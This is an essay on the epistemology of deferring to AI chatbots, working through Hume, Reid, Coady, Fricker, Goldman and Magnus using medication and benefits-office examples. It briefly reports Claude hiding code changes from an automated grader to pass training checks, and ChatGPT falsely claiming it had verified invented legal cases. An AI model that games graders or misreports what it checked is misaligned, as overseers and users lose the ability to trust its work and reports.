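# When it is rational to defer to an AI system whose reliability you cannot assess

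## What it means to defer to a source you cannot assess

To defer to a source is to believe or act on an answer because the source gave it, without evidence of one's own that would settle the question. A patient who takes a tablet on a doctor's word defers, and so does a visitor who follows a stranger's directions to the station. Philosophers have long debated when this is reasonable. The central dispute, which goes back to David Hume and Thomas Reid, is whether a hearer needs evidence of a speaker's reliability before believing the speaker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains.

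Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are a new kind of source that produces fluent answers on almost any subject. People consult them about serious matters such as health. In a June poll by KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, 29% of US adults reported using AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. These users can rarely find out how often the tool is wrong on the question at hand, or exactly what its developer trained it on.

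### What counts as deference

Suppose a person who takes sertraline, a common antidepressant, asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen for a sore back. According to Patient.info's *Can I take Sertraline and Ibuprofen together?*, the combination significantly increases the chance of serious stomach bleeding, and anyone considering it should speak to a doctor or pharmacist first. The person knows none of this and has only the chatbot's reply. They defer to the chatbot if it tells them an occasional tablet is fine and they believe it and take one.

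Using a model for ideas is different from deferring to it. The person might ask for a list of medicines that could interact badly with sertraline, then take the list to a pharmacist and rely on the pharmacist's judgement. *Dangers of deference*, a 2022 forum essay, uses the phrase "inquisitively defer" for taking an opinion as a challenge to investigate. This is hardly deference under the definition above, since someone who is still investigating an opinion does not yet believe it on anyone's authority.

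A person who has checked the chatbot's answer no longer defers to the chatbot, but much of what people call checking is deferring to a different source. The NHS's *taking ibuprofen and codeine with other medicines and herbal supplements* lists sertraline among the medicines to ask a pharmacist or doctor about before taking that painkiller. Someone who finds the page and believes it now depends on the NHS instead of the chatbot, and has no more first-hand evidence about stomach bleeding than before.

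A person can also act on a reply without believing it. Suppose the chatbot's reply is a warning, and the person takes paracetamol instead, just in case. Changing tablets has almost no downside, so even a modest chance that the warning is right can justify the change. This is deference in action only, and it needs weaker grounds than deference in belief. A reassuring reply offers no similarly safe option, because anyone who acts on it takes the risk that it is false.

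*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on how people respond to a chatbot's displayed reasoning, defines deference more narrowly, as relying on another because one perceives the other as more capable than oneself. That is often the motive, but people also defer because the pharmacy is shut or they can't afford an appointment. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), one in five people who had used AI for health information gave cost or access to care as a major reason. It seems better to leave the motive out of the definition and ask separately whether the source actually is more capable.

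### How a language model comes to state something

The training text for Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, runs to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the company's *Training Data Summary* (2026). In pre-training, the first stage, the model receives a run of words from this text and predicts the next one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the word that follows and adjusts the model's numerical weights to shrink the difference. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues describe this loop for the first version of ChatGPT in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, and later models are still built on it. If most passages about sertraline and ibuprofen mention bleeding, a continuation that mentions bleeding becomes probable. Developers filter the text beforehand, but the prediction step doesn't check it against the world, so a false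 sentence that occurs often shapes the weights just as a true one does.

A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes two common methods. In one, developers reward the outputs that people prefer. In the other, which suits mathematics and programming, they reward outputs that a computer can verify as correct. Few questions about medicines have answers that a computer can verify so simply, and a rater's approval is evidence of truth only to the extent that the rater can tell true answers from false ones. Automated grading has gaps too. Anthropic (2026) reports that in some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated grader in order to pass.

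A language model generates its reply one token at a time, drawing each from the continuations that its weights make probable. Newer models generate intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Because the draw is usually partly random, the same question can produce different answers. In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked three older models each question nine times. For single pairs of drugs, the models scored between 31% and 43% on consistency, which the team defined as the share of runs that reached the correct answer.

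Many products also connect the model to a search engine. The reply can then draw on pages the system has just retrieved, and the user can often open them. But the model still generates the wording in the same way, and it may not match the page. A hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, is written as fluently as a true answer.

### What a user may be unable to assess

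A person who gets an answer from an AI system may lack three kinds of knowledge, and can lack any one without lacking the others. They may be unable to tell whether the answer is true. They may not know the system's reliability, meaning how often its statements of this kind are true in these conditions. And they may not know how the developer built the system. People often call a system "opaque" or a "black box" without saying which of these they mean.

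It is sometimes easy to check whether a single answer is true without knowing anything about its source. A student who asks a chatbot for the root of an equation can put the number back into the equation and see whether it works, without knowing how often the chatbot gets equations wrong or what text its developer trained it on.

People can also measure a system's performance while knowing little about how it was built. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with a standard rule-based checker. In September 2025, the researchers gave GPT-5 the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients in a Turkish hospital and asked for serious interactions only. The checker had found at least one serious interaction for 84 patients, and for 55 of these (65.5%) the two systems agreed on whether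 the danger was "major" or "contraindicated". The researchers measured this agreement without ever learning which internal version of the model they were querying, or whether OpenAI altered it during the two weeks of the test.

That figure measures agreement with another tool, which is only a proxy for truth, and it doesn't show whether any particular alert is correct. Nearly half of GPT-5's alerts (349 of 726) concerned pairs for which the checker listed no interaction. A doctor who knew these totals would still not know whether the alert on the screen was one of the 349. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), which proposes standards for relying on models in high-stakes professional work, makes the general point that a source can be right on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its own reliability in a particular case.

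Someone can know how an AI system was built without knowing how reliable it is. Developers know far more than anyone else about how they made their models, but they still have to test them because they cannot work out the error rate from that knowledge alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers as alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

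Reliability also varies with the kind of question. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared chatbot answers to four patient questions about 20 cancer drugs with the fact sheets of a specialist centre. Microsoft's Copilot averaged 92.7% accuracy and Google's Gemini 97.6%. Because these systems were scored differently from GPT-5, the results do not show that one product is better than another. A person can infer little from a single high score. The person with the sore back is asking about neither cancer tablets nor intensive care, and would have to guess which result is the better guide.

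### Why "never defer" is not the answer

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) makes the classic argument against refusing to believe what you cannot assess, a policy that might seem careful. The argument concerns human experts.

Hardwig considers a person, B, who believes a proposition because an expert, A, believes it. B has not done the inquiry that supports the proposition and may lack the training to do it, or to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig holds that B's belief can still be rational, provided B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it. B's reasons concern A, and in particular whether A has done the necessary inquiry. If such reasons were not enough, Hardwig argues, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. He gives the example of a physics paper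 with 99 authors that measured the lifespan of certain particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Nobody could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig also argues that a person who insisted on independent judgement about everything would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested" beliefs. Such a person can stop depending on a particular expert by studying the subject, but no one has time to study every subject. Asking other doctors about a cardiologist helps in choosing one, but it means relying on those doctors as well. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer on matters where there is expert opinion, and that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational.

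Hardwig claims that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only that the expert knows what they are talking about, not evidence for the proposition itself. Almassi's *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects that claim but accepts that laypeople depend on experts. Almassi seems right, since learning that a competent pharmacist considers a combination dangerous surely makes it more likely that the combination is dangerous. The case against "never defer" holds either way, because a layperson lacks the evidence to settle the question without the expert, and refusing the expert's word doesn't supply it. The person with the sore back who ignores every source still has to decide whether to take the ibuprofen, and will have to guess.

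Hardwig's argument does not automatically extend to chatbots, because it requires B to have good reasons to think that A has done the inquiry. If A is a pharmacist, B can point to a degree, a licence and colleagues who would notice incompetence. Hardwig writes that "rational deference becomes impossible" when someone cannot find out who the experts are. He also allows laypeople to refuse to defer when there are grounds to suspect bias or bad faith. In the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from the dependence Hardwig describes and ask on what basis people should trust information from AI agents. It is unclear what "having done the inquiry" would mean for a model. Pharmacologists did the research and wrote much of the text that developers trained it on. But their evidence reaches the user through word prediction and a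 round of ratings, and knowing that the pharmacologists are competent gives the user no information about those two steps.

### A benefits office, and the exact question

The person with the sore back can't assess the source because they don't know pharmacology, but an institution may be unable to because of its workload. Suppose a public benefits office decides disability claims from files that may run to 150 pages of medical letters, forms and earlier decisions. A model condenses each file to a single page, and a caseworker decides the claim from that page. The caseworker could check the summary against the file, but doing so for every claim would use up the time that the summaries save. The errors are also different, because a summary can leave out the one letter that would have won the claim even when every sentence in it is true.

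In both cases, the question is whether, given what a particular person or institution knows and could reasonably find out, it is more rational to believe or act on a particular claim because the model produced it than to take the best alternative. The answer can be yes even if the claim is false, since, as Hardwig grants, a careful layperson will sometimes defer rationally and be wrong. Most philosophers of AI have asked a later question. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025), for example, asks how much weight a user should give a system once they have recognised it as an authority, meaning a source in a substantially better position to know. A user who cannot assess the system has not yet recognised it as an authority.

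One person may be able to assess a system's reliability when another person relying on the same output cannot. The head of the benefits office can have staff read a sample of files in full and count the mistakes in the summaries. A busy caseworker has only the summary and whatever the head has passed on. The claimant, who would be harmed by a mistake, may not know that a model was involved, so a policy that is rational for the office may give the claimant no reason to accept its result.

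A chatbot's reliability may differ from one claim to the next within a single reply. "Ibuprofen and sertraline together raise the risk of bleeding" is a general statement found in reference works. "You can safely take one tonight" depends on the person's age, other medicines and history of ulcers, and the chatbot may have none of this information.

Whether it is rational to defer to a chatbot also depends on the alternatives. Blotske and colleagues note that a rule-based checker finds every interaction in its own database, so it is a strong alternative for anyone who can use one. Many people, though, may be comparing the chatbot only with their own judgement. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites a KFF finding that about 42% of those who used AI for physical health advice never followed up with a professional. Hardwig held that even a lesser expert's opinion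 is better than the layperson's own, but the same may not be true of a chatbot's. ScienceAlert describes a February 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots alone reached the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, while people using those same chatbots reached it less than 35% of the time, no better than people who had no chatbot. For those users, the relevant figure to compare with their unaided judgement was the accuracy they achieved with the chatbot, not the chatbot's own accuracy.

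## Hume's demand for evidence, and what evidence a user can gather

The philosopher David Hume argued in section X of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that we should believe what people tell us only as far as our experience supports it. His main aim was to discredit reports of miracles, but the argument covers reports of every kind. A user who applied it to a chatbot would find out how often the chatbot has been right about similar questions and believe its answer to that degree. Philosophers still dispute whether anyone can do this even for human speakers.

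### Hume's argument

Hume's *Of Miracles* starts from the premise that experience is our only guide to matters of fact and sometimes misleads us. A person who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well, even if that June turns out wet. They can't blame experience, because they had already seen some wet Junes and could tell from them how uncertain the forecast was.

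Hume infers from this that a wise person "proportions his belief to the evidence". If two things have always occurred together, we may expect the second with full confidence when we meet the first. If they have occurred together only sometimes, we should count the cases on each side and subtract the smaller number from the larger. A hundred cases against fifty leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance.

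Hume's next premise is that we can never tell, just by examining a thing, what will accompany it. We learn this by repeatedly observing the two together, and he sees no reason to make an exception for testimony. Nothing in a statement itself guarantees that it is true. We believe witnesses because we have found that reports usually fit the facts. We have also learned that they fit because people mostly have decent memories, incline towards the truth and feel shame when someone catches them in a falsehood. Had experience not taught us this, he says, we would have no confidence in testimony at all.

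Trust should therefore vary with the kind of report. Hume says we should trust witnesses less when they contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. An improbable story also needs stronger testimony than an ordinary one. He gives the example of rumours about marriages in country towns, which people enjoy spreading so much that a sensible person waits for confirmation.

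The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* restates Hume's demand as an inference in four steps: (1) a speaker tells me something; (2) this speaker, or others like them, has generally been reliable when saying things of this sort; (3) so the speaker is probably reliable now; (4) so what they say is probably true. The hearer need not go through these steps consciously but must have the evidence for them. A new chatbot user has little evidence for the second step, because although they have spent a lifetime comparing people's statements with the facts, they have hardly begun to do so with the chatbot's.

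On one reading of Hume, our evidence about people can't carry over to AI systems. Faulkner (1998), in *David Hume's Reductionist Epistemology of Testimony*, argues that we learn about human nature from observing people, and that this knowledge is what justifies believing testimony. Memory, honesty and shame explain why pharmacists' statements tend to be true, but they don't explain what training does with the text that pharmacists write.

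### Coady's objection

Hume's view is the origin of reductionism, the position that we are justified in believing testimony only if we have non-testimonial evidence that the source is reliable. Global reductionists look for such evidence about testimony in general. In *Testimony* (1992), the philosopher C. A. J. Coady argued that no one could have this evidence, however we understand the "experience" that Hume appeals to.

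If the evidence for trusting testimony must come from one person's own experience, there is far too little of it. In *A Defense of Reductionism about Testimonial Justification of Beliefs*, Shogenji (2006) quotes Coady's examples: many of us have never seen a baby born, and most of us have never examined the circulation of the blood or checked the geography of the world. We believe these things on other people's word, and the claims we have checked ourselves are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of what we have accepted.

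If Hume's "experience" instead means the experience of mankind, there is plenty of it, but each of us knows about it only because other people have reported it. Using those reports to show that reports are reliable is circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a chain of informants. I rely on Bill to confirm what Alice said and on Carly to confirm that Bill is trustworthy, and the chain either comes back to Alice or never ends. Coady concluded that we may trust testimony without this kind of evidence.

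*Experience and Testimony in Hume's Philosophy* (2012) argues that Hume avoided this problem because by "experience" he meant shared experience all along and was not a reductionist. That may be right about Hume, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to justify relying on testimony without already relying on it.

Shogenji thinks that global reductionism can survive, because people confirm testimony indirectly far more often than Coady allowed. Someone hears that it has snowed in Maine and later sees a train from Maine with snow on its roof. They haven't seen the snowfall, but they have seen something that was to be expected if the report was true. Let *C* be the hypothesis that testimony is generally credible, *T* the fact that someone made the report, and *N* the sight of the snowy roof. By Bayes' theorem,

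P(*C* | *N*, *T*) = P(*C* | *T*) × P(*N* | *C*, *T*) / P(*N* | *T*).

If the snowy roof is more likely when testimony is credible than when it isn't, the fraction is greater than 1, and seeing the roof raises the probability that testimony is credible.

One objection is that the observer also needed testimony to know that the train came from Maine. Shogenji answers that the observer can treat this testimony as one more thing people have said, without assuming it is true. The two statements together give reason to expect snow on the roof only if people generally speak the truth. One such observation proves little, but people make many of them without trying, whenever a shop is open at the posted hour or a road leads where the map shows.

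This seems to answer the objection that personal evidence is too scarce, at least for testimony as a whole, but it is less useful to someone with a specific question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further objection to global reductionism, that testimony covers subjects too different to share one level of reliability. Your friends are probably right about which music they like but may often be wrong about politics. Chatbot users also get indirect confirmation when the museum turns out to be open on Monday or the recipe works. But that confirmation comes only from answers whose results they can see, and it would be rash to conclude much from a successful recipe about the chatbot's reliability on antidepressant interactions.

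### Reasons to trust one speaker on one occasion

The British philosopher Elizabeth Fricker accepts that global reduction is hopeless, since children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simply trusting adults. *Against Gullibility* (Fricker, 1994) defends local reductionism instead. On this view, a hearer needs evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement on this occasion, and can sometimes get it without showing that testimony in general is reliable.

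Roughly, Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a statement if it would be true were the speaker to assert it on this occasion. Evidence of trustworthiness has to be about the speaker. If I already know from the leaflet that ibuprofen and sertraline can cause bleeding, I know that anyone who tells me so is right, but I have learned nothing about whether to trust them, and my belief doesn't depend on their word. However, if I can independently confirm that a speaker was right in many such cases, that track record is a reason to believe their next statement.

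Hearers can also look for warning signs. *In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2009) summarises Fricker's view that a trustworthy speaker is both sincere and competent, and that the hearer should monitor the speaker for signs of lacking either quality. On this view, someone who believes a speaker without assessing them this way is gullible.

Critics reply that we often believe people about whom we have no evidence. A traveller in an unfamiliar country asks a passer-by the way to a hotel, hears that it is three blocks down the road, and seems justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Kenyon answers that the traveller can use information about the context even if they know almost nothing about the passer-by. They might reason that people rarely gain anything by misdirecting strangers. But that is a generalisation about people, and a reductionist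 must explain how the traveller learned it without depending on testimony. Fricker also allows that trust is the default for certain subjects, provided the hearer stays alert. Shogenji finds this hard to distinguish from the view Fricker set out to refute.

A person trying a chatbot for the first time has less evidence than the traveller. The traveller knows how residents learn their own streets, and will find out within three blocks whether the directions were right. The person with the sore back has no comparable idea of when chatbots get medicines right, and may never discover a wrong answer, because a risky combination of tablets often does no harm when taken once.

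Another objection is that three-year-olds surely learn from their parents, yet have not confirmed enough of what their parents say to have reasons for trusting them. Some philosophers respond by requiring reasons only of adults. In *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople can judge specialists, Goldman (2001) suggests that children may have more evidence than it appears. Adults talk to them mostly about things that both can see, like the cat or the toy under the piano, so the child can notice that speakers tend to talk about what they are in a position to know. Whichever reply is better, the case of children offers little support for trusting chatbots, because an adult user has other sources and can look for reasons.

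The objection from psychology is more serious because it concerns what adults can do. Michaelian draws on experiments in which people try to tell whether others are lying, and concludes that monitoring a speaker for untrustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. He agrees with Fricker that a hearer needs reasons to trust a speaker, but denies that monitoring usually provides them. If he is right, much of what we believe on testimony is unjustified. Other researchers, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that people detect unreliable testimony better than this.

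These experiments were about human liars. A chatbot has no face to watch, and it can state something false without anything like an intention to deceive, so its users have to look for signs of incompetence in the text. Perhaps that is easier than spotting a liar, but people have had much less practice at it, and a chatbot's prose mostly lacks the usual signs. A local reductionist would do better to rely on the chatbot's track record.

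### What sixty correct answers show

Suppose the person with the sore back asks a chatbot 60 questions about medicines, compares each answer with the official leaflet, and finds no errors. This track record is not enough to show that the chatbot is practically never wrong about medicines.

The result is compatible with a fair number of errors. If the chatbot has an error rate of *p* and its errors are independent of each other, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. With an error rate of 5%, that chance is about 4.6%. The highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, which is about 4.9%. Statisticians often estimate this limit with the rule of three, which puts it at roughly 3/*n* after *n* checks with no errors. Here that gives 3/60, or 5%.

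The true error rate may be far below 5%, but 60 checks can't show that it is. Bringing the limit down to 1% would take about 300 correct answers in a row. A single error among the 60 would raise the limit to nearly 8%. Hume's example of strong assurance, a hundred instances with one exception, gives a limit of a little under 5% by the same method. That is good enough for choosing a restaurant, but someone who takes a tablet every day based on similar answers might want a lower limit.

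The calculation also assumes that the 60 questions are a random sample of those the person will ask later. If they all came from leaflets, the result applies only to questions that leaflets answer, not to one about a patient with an old ulcer and three other prescriptions. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a single error rate for a chatbot would make little sense, because accuracy depends on the topic, the wording and what came earlier in the conversation. The developer may also have changed the system since the check. These points fit Hume's view that experience supports trust in a particular kind of report, but they make the kinds very narrow, and a user would need a fresh sample for each.

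In practice, people check the answers that are easy to check, which are mostly answers to questions they could have settled without the chatbot. The answers they check are therefore not a random sample. A nurse will notice a mistake about a common dose but, when asking about tenancy law, has nothing to compare the answer with and will probably take a plausible mistake for a correct answer.

To see how misleading this can be, suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 questions. They can easily check the answers to 60, where the chatbot's error rate is 1%, but not the other 40, where it is 20%. The chance that all 60 checked answers are correct is about 55%. If they are, the user could conclude from this flawless record that the overall error rate is below 5%, even though about eight of the 40 answers they accepted on trust are likely to be wrong.

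With human experts, success on familiar questions is better evidence about unfamiliar ones. Magnus points out that if a book is accurate wherever a reader can check it, it would be a coincidence if it became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ends. He argues that this reasoning can fail for chatbots, and gives an example from his own field, the philosophy of science. ChatGPT could answer questions about a much-discussed argument quite well. But when it was asked about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a related idea that only a handful of papers mention by that name, it once credited the thesis to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Magnus was using a 2023 model, and current ones are much more capable, but the example still shows how a good record on a well-documented subject can mislead a user about a related but obscure one.

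A layperson can build a track record for an expert even on questions the layperson could not have answered. Goldman observes that whether a layperson can judge a statement depends on when they are asked. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Similarly, a person who can't diagnose a faulty air conditioner can see whether it runs after the repair. If someone is repeatedly right about such things in advance, especially where a lucky guess is unlikely, a novice can infer that this person knows something the novice doesn't.

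Chatbot users can do this whenever an answer leads to a clear result, as when a spreadsheet formula works or a suggested setting stops a printer from jamming. Similarly, Magnus says he believes an online shop when it lists a product as out of stock. Hume could approve of that, since it is a narrow kind of report and customers soon find out if it is often wrong. The method doesn't help the caseworker in the benefits office. If a summary leaves out the decisive letter and the claim fails, nobody in the office will notice the mistake unless the claimant appeals.

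### Published scores and Coady's circle

A user who can't test a chatbot properly can look up how it did in other people's tests, which are usually much larger and better designed than anything one person could manage. But a published score is itself testimony, because the user has seen only the report and has to rely on the people who wrote the questions, decided which answers were correct, ran the system, and reported the result.

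A strict reductionist would not accept the score alone. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a hearer's reasons for trusting a source must not ultimately depend on testimony. To rely on the score, the user needs reasons to trust the testers, and those reasons will probably include the reputation of a university or a journal, which the user also knows about from other people. This is Coady's circle again, as it was when the person with the sore back treated the leaflets as correct.

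How much this matters depends on what the user already accepts. Someone who doubts all testimony can't use a test score to escape the doubt. But most people already rely on medical researchers and newspapers, and they can use this human testimony as evidence about a chatbot without arguing in a circle. Goldman describes how such trust might spread from cases that people have verified. If I have seen that a certain kind of expert gets results, I have some reason to trust the people they train or vouch for. A chain like this could run from a pharmacist whose advice has served me well to a professional body that tests chatbots. Each step weakens the support, but the user still ends up with some evidence.

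Asking the chatbot about its own reliability is circular in a much more damaging way. Magnus recalls two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. A chatbot with a search engine can now do better by linking to the case, but the evidence is then the linked page, which the lawyer still has to open.

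Who publishes a score also matters, as Hume's warning about interested witnesses implies. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The study shows that a financial interest can go with a large difference in what gets published, even when trained researchers write the reports. A developer that publishes scores for a product it sells has the same kind of interest, though the study doesn't show that AI developers slant their results.

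### Judging a chatbot as one would judge an expert

Goldman asks how a layperson could reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these. The others matter because a layperson often has no track record to consult, and chatbot users usually don't either.

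Agreement counts only if the second source could have disagreed for good reason. Goldman imagines a guru with followers who believe whatever he believes. Once we know the guru's opinion, learning that a thousand followers share it gives us no more evidence. In the language of probability, if expert *X* believes a claim *H*, then expert *Y*'s agreement supports *H* further only if

P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* believes *H*, and *H* is false).

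For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1. For someone who repeats the guru's views 80% of the time, regardless of whether they are true, both are 0.8, and the agreement is still worthless as evidence. A chatbot that has just retrieved and paraphrased an NHS page is much like a follower. A user who then reads the page and is reassured that the two agree is counting the NHS twice. Other chatbots may fail the condition too, if their developers trained them on much of the same text.

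If a pharmacist who had not seen the chatbot's answer agreed with it, that would be real evidence. But Magnus asks why someone who is going to consult traditional sources anyway should consult a chatbot at all. One reason is that a chatbot can help a person find the right source or the right question, and they don't have to believe the chatbot to use it this way.

Credentials are weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. Goldman treats a degree or a licence as a sign that established experts have found someone competent in the methods and basic facts of their field. We take it to cover far more than the examination did, because a person who has learned enough pharmacology to pass has usually learned much else and has practised on real patients. Nobody yet has comparable experience of what a chatbot's success in the same examination implies about the rest of its answers.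 Its result is better understood as evidence of how well it answers the sort of question in the test.

Magnus goes further and concludes that a chatbot "is just not the sort of thing which could be an authority". He argues that it has a model of how people write but no independent model of the world they write about, so it produces text without regard to whether it is true. He considers a counterexample in which researchers trained a language model only on records of Othello games and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's representation of the board would be mixed up with everything else people have written about Othello, including Shakespeare's play.

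This is a reason to expect occasional strange errors, but the conclusion is too strong. On Hume's account, a concern for truth matters because it helps explain why a source's statements fit the facts. If experience showed that a system's answers to some kind of question were right 99 times in 100, a follower of Hume could believe them to that degree without deciding whether the system cares about anything, but the user lacks that experience.

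A user can still gather some evidence about interests. A layperson can often find out who pays an expert, and can just as easily find out who sells a chatbot. Knowing who sells it is a reason to be cautious about the company's claims for its product, and perhaps about the chatbot's shopping advice. But the user learns little from this about the reply on ibuprofen, because the developer has no obvious stake in either answer. A more relevant bias may come from training on people's ratings, which can favour answers that people like. The user can't tell from a single reassuring reply whether this has happened.

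If I can follow a source's argument and confirm its premises, I have my own grounds for the conclusion and no longer need to trust the source. If I can't, Goldman suggests that I may still learn something from watching experts debate. When one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly has no answer, the first probably knows more. He adds that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without superior knowledge. Such replies are even weaker evidence of knowledge when they come from a chatbot, which can produce a quick, well-organised rebuttal to almost any objection, including a correct one. Its explanations are mainly useful for the claims in them that a user can look up.

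A user can also ask whether an answer is plausible, though Magnus thinks this works only for rejecting a chatbot's answers. He could tell from the name of the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis alone that Popper and Lewis should not be on the list. Plausibility can also count in favour of a person's answer, because people usually indicate whether they are asserting something or guessing. Magnus holds that a chatbot makes no such distinction, and that its confident or tentative wording is unconnected with the claim it accompanies. That may not be true of every current model, but a user would need evidence that a particular model's wording is informative. Someone who knows no pharmacology would find "An occasional tablet is fine" reasonable whether or not it was true.

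Readers rely on style more than they may realise. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because it is hard to learn a subject's language without learning some of its content. Magnus borrows the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between fluency in a field's language and the ability to contribute to the field. In people the two tend to go together, with some glib exceptions. A language model is trained directly to produce text like that of experts, so it can acquire the fluency without the knowledge that usually comes with it.

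Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people who understand a medical topic write about it fluently, and only 20% of those who don't. A reader who starts with even odds that a writer understands the topic should raise the probability to 80% on seeing fluent prose, because such prose is four times as likely from someone who understands. Now suppose that a chatbot writes fluently in 99% of both its correct and its incorrect answers. A reader who starts with even odds that an answer is correct should stay at even odds after seeing that it is fluent. The same result holds for any figures, as long as fluency is equally common in correct and incorrect answers.

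Style might still help to tell a capable chatbot from a very crude one, but it can't help the person with the sore back decide whether this reply is one of the chatbot's mistakes. That person learned to trust good prose by reading human authors, and the habit will make the reply seem better supported than it is.

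## Believing by default: Reid, Coady and Burge

The person with the sore back is poorly placed to meet Hume's demand, because they have no record of how often the chatbot has been right about combinations of medicines. Non-reductionists think a hearer doesn't need such a record, because we have a presumptive right to believe what people tell us. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a hearer is justified in believing a statement unless they have a defeater indicating that it is false or unlikely to be true. A defeater is a consideration that cancels or weakens the justification.

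Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives an example. You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says Spokane. You have no evidence either way about her honesty. Non-reductionists say you may simply believe her.

If the same right covered chatbots, the person could believe "An occasional tablet is fine" without knowing anything about the chatbot's reliability, unless something they knew counted against it. Thomas Reid, C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge give the main arguments for this right. Reid starts from the fact that people are naturally truthful, Coady from the fact that we can understand them, and Burge from the fact that they are rational. A language model might resemble human speakers in one of these respects but not the others.

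### Reid's two principles

Reid, a Scottish contemporary and critic of Hume, published his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* in 1764. In the chapter on testimony, reprinted in *The Philosophy of Reid*, he claims that God has given us two principles that "tally with each other". Veracity is a propensity to speak the truth and to use words so that they convey what we really think. Even of the greatest liars, Reid says that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times". Credulity is the matching disposition to trust other people's veracity and believe what they say. One can set out his argument as follows:

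1. People are naturally disposed to tell the truth.
2. People are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them.
3. These dispositions fit each other, so that believing what one hears usually leads to true beliefs.
4. A hearer may rely on a natural disposition that usually leads to true beliefs, unless there is reason not to.
5. Therefore, a hearer may believe what people say, unless there is reason not to.

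Reid defends the claim that credulity is natural by pointing out that small children are the least suspicious people. If we learned to trust others through reasoning and experience, trust would grow as those did, and small children would be the most suspicious. He thinks children could learn nothing without credulity. Adults would not do much better, since most of them could not find reasons to believe a thousandth of what they hear.

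The hearer's disposition to believe still operates when the speaker is a chatbot. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, mentions the ELIZA effect, the tendency to project human characteristics onto a computer program without noticing. A user probably feels much the same pull to believe a friendly, well-written reply from a chatbot as one from a person.

A counterpart to veracity is harder to find in a language model. Reid thinks that people tell the truth unless something holds them back, but need a motive to lie. He compares telling the truth to eating, which we would do from appetite alone, and lying to taking medicine, which nobody does without a further purpose. A language model needs no motive to produce a false sentence, because it generates true and false sentences by the same steps.

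A model may inherit some veracity from the people who wrote its training text. Most of them were trying to tell the truth most of the time, and a model that predicts their words will often repeat what they got right. But the text also includes their novels, advertisements and jokes. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a paper on how far models track the truth, argues that a model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". On this account, the human origin of the text supports a model's output only if the corrections that kept people's statements accurate survive training. The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than details such as who said something or what would count against it. For example, a pharmacist might write that a tablet is fine unless the patient has had an ulcer. If the prediction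 is right, a model is more likely to keep the pharmacist's manner than the exception for ulcers.

Post-training offers a better counterpart to Reid's principle of veracity, our tendency to tell the truth. Rewarding answers that a computer can verify is about as close as training comes to this, but a computer can verify few answers about medicines. Developers also reward whatever raters find convincing. Reid thought our truthfulness and credulity fit each other because a benevolent creator wanted us to learn from one another. A chatbot's replies fit our credulity partly because a company adjusted them until people approved, which can make a reply easier to believe without making it more likely to be true.

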